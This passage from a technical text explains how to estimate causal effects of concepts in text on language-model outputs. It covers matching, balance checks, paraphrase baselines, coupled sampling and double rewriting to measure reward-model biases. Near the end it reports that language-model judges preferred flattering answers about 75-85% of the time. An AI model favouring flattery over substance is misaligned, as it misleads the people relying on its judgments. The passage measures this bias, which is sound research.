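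Political scientists who match texts usually don't have this problem, because the cause they study lies outside the text. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), Margaret Roberts, Brandon Stewart and Richard Nielsen asked how censorship affects what Chinese social media users write afterwards. They compared pairs of users who had written nearly identical posts, only one of which had been deleted by censors. Their method matches texts on topics and on the words that predict the treatment. When the target concept is service, the words that best predict the treatment are the ones about the waiter, and those have to differ between the matched texts.

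Adding features makes overlap harder to achieve, even when none of them directly encodes the concept. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study the usual requirement that every text's propensity score lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Under this requirement, no classifier can predict the concept from the features with accuracy above $1-\eta$. An analyst can use this limit to test an embedding. If a classifier tells good service from bad with 99% accuracy, $\eta$ is at most 0.01, and some reviews have almost no comparable reviews in the other group. Lower accuracy is only weak evidence of overlap, since a better classifier might do well.

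D'Amour and colleagues also limit how far the two groups can differ. With groups of equal size, $\eta=0.1$ and uncorrelated features, the average difference per feature can be at most

$$\frac{2.67}{\sqrt{p}}\ \text{standard deviations}$$

where $p$ is the number of features. That allows 0.84 standard deviations with ten features, but only about 0.10 with the 768 in BERT's embedding. Correlated features relax the limit, and real embeddings have many of those. Still, the assumption is much stronger for a long list of numbers than for a few labels.

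The solution is to discard the information that reveals the concept and keep whatever else affects the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, do this by reducing each text to two predictions from a language model, one of the outcome if the text had the concept and one of the outcome if it did not. The analyst estimates a propensity score from these predictions, then combines the score and the predictions in a doubly robust estimate. Unlike the embedding trained on star ratings, each prediction holds the concept fixed, so two texts that differ only in the concept should get the same pair of predictions.

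They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star ones. They generated the outcome artificially, so they knew the true effect. The outcome depended on whether the product was a CD in all eight settings, and also on the review's sentiment in four of them. The method's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for an estimate that used only the language model's predictions. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of repetitions, but the simpler method's intervals almost never contained it.

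Gui and Veitch also looked at whether polite complaints to a US financial regulator were more likely to get a response within 15 days. In the raw data, the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower for polite complaints, but after adjustment it was 20 points higher. No one knows the true effect, but the reversal shows how much the estimate can depend on the adjustment.

One of the two predictions is always an extrapolation. The part of the model that predicts outcomes for negative reviews is trained only on negative reviews, but it must also make a prediction for every positive one. It will be accurate only if it has learned to ignore the words that merely express the sentiment. Gat and colleagues' trained embedding must learn something similar, but it is trained on counterfactual pairs.

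### How many matches to use

Averaging over several matches helps until the added matches become too dissimilar. In Gat and colleagues' tests, ten matches were better than one for every method. Averaging ten random reviews (error 0.54) was almost as accurate as using the single best match from the trained embedding (error 0.52), which suggests that much of the error with one match is random. For the trained embedding, the benefit peaked at about 20 matches and had disappeared by 100.

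These figures come from a small pool and a test of individual effects, so they are not a general rule. Averaging an effect over hundreds of texts already cancels most of the random error, so an analyst estimating an average effect can use fewer, closer matches. Trying several numbers of matches and reporting all the results is better than choosing one number in advance without evidence.

The analyst must also decide whether one text can serve as the match for several originals. Reusing texts generally gives closer matches, but the result may then depend on a few of them. Suppose one review is the match for 100 of 500 originals and each of the other 400 has its own. The random error from the matches is then as large as with only 24 equally used reviews, because

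$$\frac{500^2}{100^2+400\times 1^2}\approx 24$$

The confidence interval has to account for this reuse of texts. Stuart reports that the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, had done better than other methods in comparisons. But Abadie and Imbens proved in 2008 that the standard bootstrap is not generally valid for nearest-neighbour matching with reused texts, so their variance formulas are safer.

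### When to drop a text

Some texts have no good match, and keeping a bad match adds bias. Analysts usually set a *caliper*, a maximum distance between matched texts, and leave out any text with no match within it. For propensity scores, a common choice is a quarter of a standard deviation of the score's log-odds. Embedding distances have no such convention, so the analyst can read pairs at various distances and set the caliper where the texts stop being comparable.

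Dropping texts that have no acceptable match changes the population the estimate describes. In the earlier example with 40 bad-service reviews, good service would add 0.5 stars to the 12 that praise the food and 1.5 stars to the 28 that don't, an average of 1.2. Good-service reviews that don't praise the food are rare, so suppose 14 of the 28 have no match and are dropped. The average over the remaining 26 reviews is 1.04 stars, even if every match is perfect.

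The analyst should therefore describe the dropped texts as well as count them. Stuart suggests defining the exclusion by one or two features that readers can understand. For example, "reviews of bad service that don't praise the food, at restaurants with fewer than ten reviews" is more useful than "reviews beyond a cosine distance of 0.4". If the question was about the dropped texts, matching is the wrong method, and the analyst should edit those texts instead.

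### Which balance checks to report

The standard check compares the originals with their matches on each feature:

$$d=\frac{\bar z_{\text{originals}}-\bar z_{\text{matches}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation among the originals before matching. Stuart cites a guideline that $d$ should be between −0.25 and 0.25, and that the ratio of the two groups' variances should be between 0.5 and 2. If the originals have 120 words on average, the matches 90 and the standard deviation is 60, then $d$ is 0.5, which is too large.

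A significance test is not a substitute, because its result depends on the number of pairs. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is highly significant with 1,000 texts in each group ($z=4.5$) but not significant with 100 ($z=1.4$). An analyst could therefore make the groups look better balanced by discarding data.

For text, the check should include some features that the matching did not use, such as length, spelling mistakes, exclamation marks, price and the strength of the praise. If matching on labels or an embedding has also balanced these, there is some reason to hope that it has balanced unmeasured features too. It also helps to convert each imbalance into stars. If each extra word lowers the rating by 0.005 stars, a gap of 30 words changes it by 0.15 stars, which may matter little when estimating the effect of food but a lot when estimating the effect of noise.

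Averages can also look balanced when the individual pairs are poor, so people should read some of the pairs. In *Matching with Text Data* (2020), Reagan Mozer and colleagues had people rate the similarity of document pairs from more than 100 matching methods. Propensity scores tended to produce pairs that were not comparable. A model trained on the ratings could predict how people would judge new pairs. For an effect study, raters should ignore the target concept, such as service, and judge everything else, because a pair is only useful if its texts differ on that concept.

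## Checking the pairs and comparing them with harmless rewording

Balance checks suit matched texts, which always differ in many small ways. Edited texts should meet a stricter standard, with the two versions the same except for the intended change and any consequences the analyst chose to allow. Five checks find most faults. The first three need only the texts, so the analyst can run them before seeing any output from the model under test.

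### Five checks, in order

The first check is whether the edit changed the target concept as intended. If the edit should make the service good, a person who reads only the edited review should conclude that the service was good. For thousands of pairs, a classifier can replace the person, but it may have learned the wrong cue. If good service and good food tend to occur together, a classifier can appear to recognise good service by detecting praise for the food. It would then pass an edit that improved only the food. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) warn of this risk with images in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. They suggest resampling the data so that the properties are independent before training the classifier.

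The next step is to check the features that should stay fixed. Classifiers or human judges can compare concepts such as food and noise across the two versions, and a program can compare numbers, names and spelling mistakes. Mediators don't belong among these features when the goal is to estimate a total effect.

The next step is to measure how much of the text changed in each pair, to find the pairs most worth reading. Failed edits tend to change the text least, and rewrites with invented details tend to change it most.

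The fourth check is a null edit, which sets the concept to the value it already has. For example, the analyst tells the rewriter to make the service bad in a review that already complains about it. The exact counterfactual is then the original review, so the analyst can directly measure the error as any change in the model's output. In the invented example of the rewriter that fixes typos, null edits would raise the scores of negative texts by 0.05 on average and those of positive texts by 0.20, the same as the mean errors of its real edits.

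The null edit may reveal less about a real rewriter, which may leave a text alone when there is nothing to change. Some methods pass by design. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) proves that its method returns the original after a null edit, however few computation steps it uses. Passing is therefore only weak evidence about how a method handles other edits, though failing is still a clear warning. Monteiro and colleagues repeat the null edit several times, which makes small distortions easier to see.

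A final check is to reverse the edit. If the rewriter makes a rude waiter polite and then rude again, the model's score should return to its original value. If it doesn't, the first rewrite probably made a lasting change, such as correcting the spelling. Some loss is normal, though. When "the waiter rolled his eyes" becomes "the waiter was friendly", the rewriter can't recover the rolled eyes from the second version. Monteiro and colleagues likewise note that perfect reversal requires a process that can run backwards without losing information, which is hard to establish for real data.

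### Faults that get through

The checks correspond to three properties that Monteiro and colleagues take from Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. Write $r(x,c')$ for the result of rewriting text $x$ to have the value $c'$, and $C(x)$ for the value that a text has. If $c$ is the original value, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{effectiveness:}\quad & C\big(r(x,c')\big)=c'\\
\text{composition:}\quad & r(x,c)=x\\
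\text{reversibility:}\quad & r\big(r(x,c'),c\big)=x
\end{aligned}$$

Effectiveness covers the first two checks if $C$ includes all the concepts that matter. Composition corresponds to the null edit. The measure of how much text changed has no counterpart, because an exact counterfactual may differ from the original by one word or fifty.

No single property is enough. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a method that always returns the original, which scores perfectly on composition and reversibility but is useless. Other faulty rewriters have different patterns:

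| Rewriter | Target changed | Other features kept | Null edit harmless | Reversal works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every text unchanged | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixes typos in every rewrite | yes | all but spelling | no | no |
| Switches a lawyer's speciality along with the gender | yes | all but speciality | yes | yes |
| Changes the adjectives but leaves "2 out of 10" | partly | yes | yes | yes |

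The third rewriter is the most dangerous because its fault shows up only if the analyst thought to list the speciality. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test that could help: make several changes in different orders or all at once, and compare the results. Changing the gender and then setting the speciality to tax law produces a woman who practises tax law. If the speciality were set first, changing the gender would overwrite it, and the mismatch between the two results would expose the fault. But this test also works only if the analyst suspects the speciality enough to edit it.

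### Two recent pipelines

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use edits to make a classifier ignore gender. They average its predictions over two versions of each biography, one about a man and one about a woman, so faulty edits would distort the average.

Claude Opus writes the edits. It must change every sign of the person's gender, including first names inside e-mail addresses, and leave everything else alone, even awkward phrasing. It can also mark an edit as impossible. Claude Sonnet then judges the rewrite, seeing only the input text, the rewrite and the target. If the rewrite fails, Opus corrects it once and Sonnet judges it again. A program checks that the rewrite differs from the original, contains no word such as "attorney", has gender markers that fit the edit, is 0.75 to 1.30 times the original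 length and adds no substitute job title. The researchers discard any rewrite that still fails.

The editor's reasoning can't affect the judge's ratings, but the judge is told which text is the original and what change to expect. Human labellers who see single texts in random order have less information that could bias them. The editor and judge models also come from the same company and may miss the same faults.

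Shin and Sala rely on programs alone. Their rewrites must keep every number and the same count of negations, and must not add web addresses. They must also share enough content words with the original, measured by

$$J=\frac{\text{number of content words in both texts}}{\text{number of content words in either text}}$$

The limits depend on the edit. A shortened text must have a $J$ of at least 0.55 and be 55% to 92% as long as the original, while a text with added hedging must have a $J$ of at least 0.70 and be 95% to 140% as long as the original.

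Rules like these are easy to run and inspect, but a rewrite can obey them and still change the meaning. "The waiter was not rude" and "the waiter was not polite" each contain one negation but mean different things. In one of Shin and Sala's examples, a restaurant review is shortened so that "I love the outside patio" becomes a mention of a "nice" patio, and "I really like this place" becomes "I like this place". The rewrite passed every check, but a model might rate it lower because its praise is weaker rather than because it is shorter. Shin and Sala acknowledge that the checks don't guarantee that a rewrite preserves what the model should be judging.

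### What happens when failed edits are discarded

Strict checks can also limit what a study can measure. Shin and Sala's machine-written rewrites of a collection of research papers failed the number check, so only mechanical edits to the structure of the text remained. For those papers, they could measure sensitivity to formatting but not to wordiness.

The test set in Matton, Picard and colleagues' study includes 291 biographies of paralegals. A biography qualified only if it contained no explicit job title and the editor could produce male, female and neutral versions of it. A biography that discusses the person's experience as a woman in law might not qualify, although gender could matter more there than in most others.

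The resulting error has a simple form. Let $\tau$ be the effect for one text, let $K$ be 1 if the pair survives the checks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share that survives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau\mid K=1]-\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau,K)}{p}$$

Discarding pairs does not bias the average effect if the chance of keeping a pair is unrelated to the size of its effect. In the worst case, the average shifts by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations of the individual effects, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs kept. That is 0.23 standard deviations if 95% of the pairs are kept, and 0.58 if 75% are.

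Instead of assuming the worst about the failures, an analyst can hand-edit a random sample of them. If the effect is 0.20 among the 80% of pairs that survived and 0.35 among the hand-edited ones, the average for the whole collection is about 0.23. The analyst can also compare the kept and dropped originals on length, topic and the model's score, because the originals are available either way. When the aim is to rank two concepts, both estimates should use only the texts for which both edits succeeded.

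### Would any rewording have done the same?

A pair can pass every check and still mislead, because language models sometimes change their answers after a trivial change in wording. Yang and colleagues showed this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference. When they swapped the gender, an eight-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9% of the questions differently. Taken alone, this result suggests that about one in seven of the model's answers depends on gender.

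They then left the gender unchanged and had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in each question. This changed 14.1% of the answers, or about 130. The gender swap changed about 137, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.27$).

The result for a 70-billion-parameter version was different. The gender swap changed 7.4% of its answers and rewording changed 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference ($p=0.04$). The larger model also changed its answers less often overall.

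Yang and colleagues argue that every counterfactual test needs a *paraphrase baseline* of this kind to address the problem of multiple treatment versions. If harmless rewording changes the output as much as the counterfactual edit does, the analyst can't attribute the edit's effect to the concept.

### Matching the amount of rewording

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of the entire case would therefore understate the swap's effect, while comparing a complete rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would overstate the effect of the rewrite.

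They therefore measure each edit's distance from the original in tokens, as a share of the original's length. GPT-5.2 then gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose distance is within half a percentage point of the edit's. If no attempt is close enough, the researchers generally keep the closest one below the target. For a gender swap that changed a single token, the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

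This worked for 98% of the gender edits but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. The failed paraphrases all changed too little, which biases the comparison toward showing a larger effect for the targeted edit. This makes a finding of no difference more convincing and a finding that the edit had a larger effect less convincing.

However, edits that change the same number of words may not change equally important ones. Replacing "somewhat" may affect a model much less than replacing a symptom with a synonym. The type of edit matters too. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making supposedly harmless edits, reports that realistic typos lowered average accuracy on 1,172 test questions by 2.3 percentage points, and extra spaces by 0.34. An analyst can use several kinds of harmless edit to check whether the conclusion depends on the kind chosen.

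### Measuring and testing the difference

The flip rate counts only changed decisions. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate registers nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

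It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely separate ones, and equals about 0.02 in this example. For each text, they subtract the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the targeted edit:

$$\Delta_i=\mathrm{JSD}(\text{original},\text{edit})-\mathrm{JSD}(\text{original},\text{paraphrase})$$

A one-sided paired $t$-test then shows whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. The same test applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the flip rate and two measures of agreement between the old and new answers, the texts are resampled many times, with each text's edit and paraphrase kept together.

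In simulations, the two divergences detected effects far more often than the other three measures. The agreement measures failed completely when nearly all answers were the same, such as when a model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases. When there was no true effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

### Does the baseline overturn earlier findings?

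MedPerturb, a benchmark from 2025, contains 100 descriptions of patients. For each patient, a model decides whether they can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The MedPerturb paper reported that changes to gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts.

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language uncertain or made it colourful. These four edits, three decisions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five showed more change than the matched paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Colourful language flipped that model's decisions about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

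The 120 tests cover 24 comparisons, each repeated with five different measures, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence. Two of the 24 comparisons were significant on at least one measure, which is more informative than a count out of 120.

The results for style were quite different with another baseline, in which the researchers only added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment". Uncertain and colourful language had significantly more effect than this baseline on several decisions, in both models. But these edits changed much more text than the added sentence did. The effects of the gender edits were not significantly different from those of either baseline.

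Two controls show that the method is neither far too strict nor far too lenient. In the positive control, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, while paraphrasing almost never changed it. The negative control used the same question but made the patient one year older instead. For the smaller model, only one of the five measures reached the usual 5% threshold, and only barely ($p=0.046$). The positive control is weak evidence that the method can detect ordinary bias, though, because a test that detects a change in almost every answer could still miss a change in one out of twenty.

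### Finding a consistent direction

The tests so far compare amounts of change. When the analyst expects a change in a particular direction, a regression can estimate it. Yang and colleagues did this with biographies of professors and nurses, using two Qwen models and equal numbers of men and women in each profession. For each biography, they subtracted the log-odds of "professor" for the paraphrase from those for the gender-swapped version, and fitted

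$$\Delta_i=\beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Half the swaps go each way, so a general tendency of rewording to favour one profession cancels out.

The estimate was about −0.5 for both models, with very strong statistical evidence. A shift of that size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%, but the models' probabilities were rarely close to 50%. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so this consistent gender bias almost never changed their answers on this task. For the larger model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

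The regression is less reliable when every edit goes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also applied it to Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment in which an earlier study had found that GPT-2 disadvantaged Asian men. Changing white patients to Asian ones shifted GPT-2's log-odds of giving treatment by −0.004 relative to the paraphrase and by −0.087 relative to an added sentence, and only the second shift was significant. For Black patients, the two estimates were +0.117 and +0.034. Switching the baseline moved both estimates by 0.083, about as much as the effects themselves, because each estimate included the baseline's own effect on the output.

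They also repeated the original study's 28 comparisons between groups. Five were significant after correction, and in four of those a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on the racial explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model can respond to both race and wording, and testing each effect separately doesn't show whether the two effects differ.

### Why 0 of 14 is not proof of fairness

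DiscrimEval, a benchmark from 2023, contains 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that differed from his in gender, race or age. In the larger Llama model, changing the man's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles had a significantly greater effect than a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures, in either model.

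The five measures do not record whether a change favours the person, which matters here because the tests were evidently responding to something other than the average shift. The profile that came closest to significance, a 20-year-old, had $p=0.007$ but an average shift of only 0.06. The Black profile had a shift of 1.00, but its smallest $p$-value was 0.032.

A simple model explains how a consistent effect can disappear. Suppose rewording moves each score up or down at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and changing the concept adds a constant shift $\delta$. The typical size of the change, measured as the root mean square, is

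$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3 and $\sigma$ is 1, the typical change grows from 1.00 to 1.04, which is hard to detect. But the average signed change over 900 texts would be 0.3 with a standard error of 0.033, about nine standard errors from zero.

The same may be true of DiscrimEval. If the shift for the Black profile varied across the 70 decisions with a standard deviation of 2, its average of 1.00 would be more than four standard errors from zero. Yang and colleagues did not run this test, because their regression compares opposite directions of one change and the profiles are separate categories. Their result shows that the profiles don't change the output more than rewording does, but not whether the changes consistently favour one group, which auditors usually want to know.

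### How to read a null result

Yang and colleagues note that a null result means an effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, not necessarily that it is absent. A confidence interval makes this clearer than a $p$-value does. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the reported difference of 0.8 points and $p$-value imply a standard error of about 1.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with the share of answers changed by the gender swap being anywhere from about two points lower than the share changed by rewording to about three points higher.

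The medical samples are also small. Suppose a paraphrase flips 6% of a model's decisions and a gender swap flips 12%. With 100 patients and independent flips, the difference would typically have a $p$-value of about 0.07. The corrected significance threshold in the MedPerturb analysis was 0.004, so the flip-rate test would usually miss this difference.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Yang and colleagues point out that such changes make the baseline too large and real effects harder to detect. People should therefore check the paraphrases as carefully as the targeted edits, without knowing how the model responded.

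The baseline is still necessary, because without it 14.9% looks like evidence of gender bias. An analyst should also report the average signed change with its confidence interval, and use several paraphrases per text so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of synonym.

### Sensitivity to wording and random sampling

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. This randomness is separate from sensitivity to wording. An analyst can avoid the randomness by reading the probabilities directly, which is practical for a yes-or-no answer but not for a long explanation.

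Yang and colleagues measured variation from random sampling on MedPerturb by drawing ten answers to each prompt. For every patient, they pooled the answers to the original and edited prompts and repeatedly shuffled them between the two groups to estimate how much the groups would differ by chance. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had more effect than chance, including two gender swaps with the larger model. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect had not been distinguishable from that of paraphrasing. The two tests use different measures, which may explain part of the contrast, but the results suggest that ruling out random sampling is not enough.

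*Coupled sampling* removes this randomness from a comparison by using the same random numbers for both prompts. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe one way to do it. At each step $t$, the model has a score $\ell_t(w)$ for every possible token $w$. Adding a random number $U_t(w)$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel, and choosing the token with the highest total,

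$$w_t=\arg\max_w\big[\ell_t(w)+U_t(w)\big]$$

gives every token exactly its usual probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the output depends only on the prompt and the model.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 60% to 55%. If the two answers are sampled with separate random numbers, they differ 49% of the time, but they would differ 48% of the time even if the edit had no effect. If they are sampled with shared random numbers, they differ 5% of the time, and would never differ if the edit had no effect. The average effect is −5 points in both cases, but shared numbers make it much easier to detect.

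Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, rather than its prompt, to place the Louvre in Rome. They worked out random numbers that could have produced the original model's sentences, then reused those numbers to generate text with the edited model. Even continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed, by roughly 10% to 15% in edit distance. The same technique works for changes to the prompt if the analyst controls the sampling.

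Reusing the same random numbers does not reduce sensitivity to wording, because a paraphrase still changes the scores $\ell_t(w)$. It also helps less with long outputs. Once one token differs, the model continues from two different texts, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences quickly grew into large ones. For long answers, the analyst still needs to average over many sets of random numbers.

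## Correcting the estimate for unwanted changes

Once the checks find a flaw, the analyst can try to improve the rewriter or correct the estimate. Some corrections work without a list of the rewriter's accidental changes, while others require measuring each one.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A rewrite changes the target concept, but it may also change other features of the text. Reber and colleagues therefore have the rewriter, a language model, change the concept and then change it back. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), compares the scores of these two rewrites and leaves out the original's score.

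In the misspelt film review whose reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, the second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives an effect of zero instead of −2.0.

Write $r(x,c)$ for the rewrite of text $x$ that gives the concept the value $c$, with 1 for having the concept and 0 for lacking it. If $n_1$ of the $n$ texts have the concept and $n_0$ lack it, the three averages are

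$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,C_i=1}\Big[f\big(r(r(x_i,0),1)\big)-f\big(r(x_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,C_i=0}\Big[f\big(r(x_i,1)\big)-f\big(r(r(x_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}}=\frac{n_1}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}}+\frac{n_0}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}$$

In the invented typo example, the single-rewrite estimate was 0.125 instead of the correct 0.20. With double rewriting, every rewrite has clean spelling, so the positive ones score 0.70 and the negative ones score 0.50, whichever came first. All three averages are then 0.20.

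The second rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides a text's features into three kinds: the target concept $c$, features $z$ that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and features $o$ that it may change by accident, such as spelling. The proof then relies on two assumptions.

*Direction independence* means that the rewriter leaves the same distribution of accidental features whether it is adding the concept or removing it. *Additivity* means that the score is a sum of separate parts:

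$$f(c,z,o)=g(c,z)+h(o)$$

Take a text that has the concept. The first rewrite has the features $(0,z,o')$ and the second has $(1,z,o'')$, where $o'$ and $o''$ are whatever the rewriter happened to leave. The expected difference between their scores is

$$g(1,z)+\mathbb{E}[h(o'')]-g(0,z)-\mathbb{E}[h(o')]=g(1,z)-g(0,z)$$

The two averages of $h$ cancel because $o'$ and $o''$ have the same distribution. Under additivity, the remaining difference is the one exact counterfactuals would give, since their $h(o)$ terms would also cancel. Averaging over the texts that have the concept gives the ATT. The same argument with the order reversed gives the ATU, and the weighted average of the two is the ATE. If the scores are bounded, the random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

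The two accidental results only have to match on average, not in every pair. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as one set of conditions under which imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer, and they don't claim that every rewriter meets them.

### When the correction fails

Suppose the rewriter still fixes every typo, but also makes a text longer when it makes the tone positive and returns it to normal length when it makes the tone negative. If the extra length adds 0.30 to the score, every positive rewrite scores 1.00 and every negative one 0.50. The double-rewrite estimate is then 0.50, but the true effect is 0.20. As long as additivity holds, the bias is the average amount the accidental features add to the score in the positive rewrites minus the average amount they add in the negative ones.

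Other rewriters cause different errors in the same example:

| What the rewriter does | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes every typo | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Fixes the typos in half of the misspelt texts each time | 0.163 | 0.219 |
| Fixes every typo and lengthens positive rewrites | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| Never touches spelling, but fails to change the tone 20% of the time | 0.16 | 0.128 |

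The single-rewrite estimate is closer to the truth with the longer positive rewrites. This is partly luck, because the errors from spelling and length have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The rewriter that fixes half of the misspelt texts violates direction independence in a less obvious way. It treats both directions alike, but it fixes further texts on the second pass, so the second rewrites contain fewer typos than the first. One remedy is to compare each rewrite with a rephrasing that keeps the concept, as Guo and colleagues did with angry posts. In the typo example, this design would give exactly 0.20, provided that the rewriter fixes as many typos when it keeps the tone as when it changes it.

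Double rewriting also makes failed edits distort the estimate more, because a pair shows an effect only if both rewrites succeed. If each succeeds 80% of the time and the failures are independent, only 64% of the pairs show the effect. The analyst should check that each rewrite changed the concept as intended and redo the ones that failed.

Additivity can fail even if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. Suppose a rewriter turns everything into a bulleted list, and a positive tone adds 0.30 to the score of ordinary prose but only 0.05 to the score of a list. If 80% of the originals are prose and the rest are lists, the average effect is 0.25, but the double-rewrite estimate is 0.05 because both rewrites are lists.

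A second rewrite can also fail to restore the original level of the concept. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data is labeled "not positive" but calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. GPT-4o changed this to "a wonderful example", and the reward rose from 0.100 to 0.102. When GPT-4o then made the answer negative, the phrase became "a disappointing example", and the reward fell to 0.051. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.002 because it compares mild approval with enthusiasm, while the double rewrite gives 0.052 because it compares criticism with enthusiasm. When the originals are mostly neutral, the two methods measure different effects, and the double-rewrite estimate doesn't show how much a more positive tone would raise the reward of the original texts.

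### How RATE did in tests

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on data in which they controlled the link between the target concept and another feature. In the vowel experiment, which used an open reward model called FsfairX, the difference between group averages and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a small model that classifies sentiment. They selected just over 9,000 film reviews in eleven mixes. In the first mix, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The difference in the model's output between long and short reviews grew steeply across the mixes, as expected, because a growing share of the long reviews were positive. Both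 rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

A third test used 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward model, ArmoRM, is unknown, but changing how often helpful responses were also complex shouldn't alter it much. As the link between helpfulness and complexity grew stronger, the difference between group averages rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed fairly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed less than the other.

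An analyst can run the same kind of test on new data by resampling the texts to strengthen or weaken a suspected link. If the estimate changes, the errors aren't cancelling, but a stable estimate may still be wrong. For example, with the rewriter that lengthens positive texts, the double-rewrite estimate would be 0.50 for every mix of originals.

### Does length really raise the reward?

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the differences between group averages, while the estimated effects of sentiment were larger. The company NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, NCSOFT's model improved less on length than the group averages suggest, and it may have started to penalise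 complexity.

In the published samples, ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers to general questions give an average length effect of 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. The effect is positive for all eight answers with single rewrites but negative for three with double rewrites. Lengthening the answer about solid-state drives raised its reward by 0.040, but shortening the lengthened version lowered it by only 0.010, so most of the gain seems to have come from the rewriting rather than the length.

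Eight answers are too few to settle the matter, and there is another possible explanation. The instructions asked for a "longer" or "shorter" answer without saying by how much. If GPT-4o shortened the longer versions only slightly, or kept the explanations it had added, the double-rewrite estimate would be small even for a model that rewards length. Reporting the word counts of both rewrites would help show whether this happened.

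### Later uses and signs of trouble

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The language models preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

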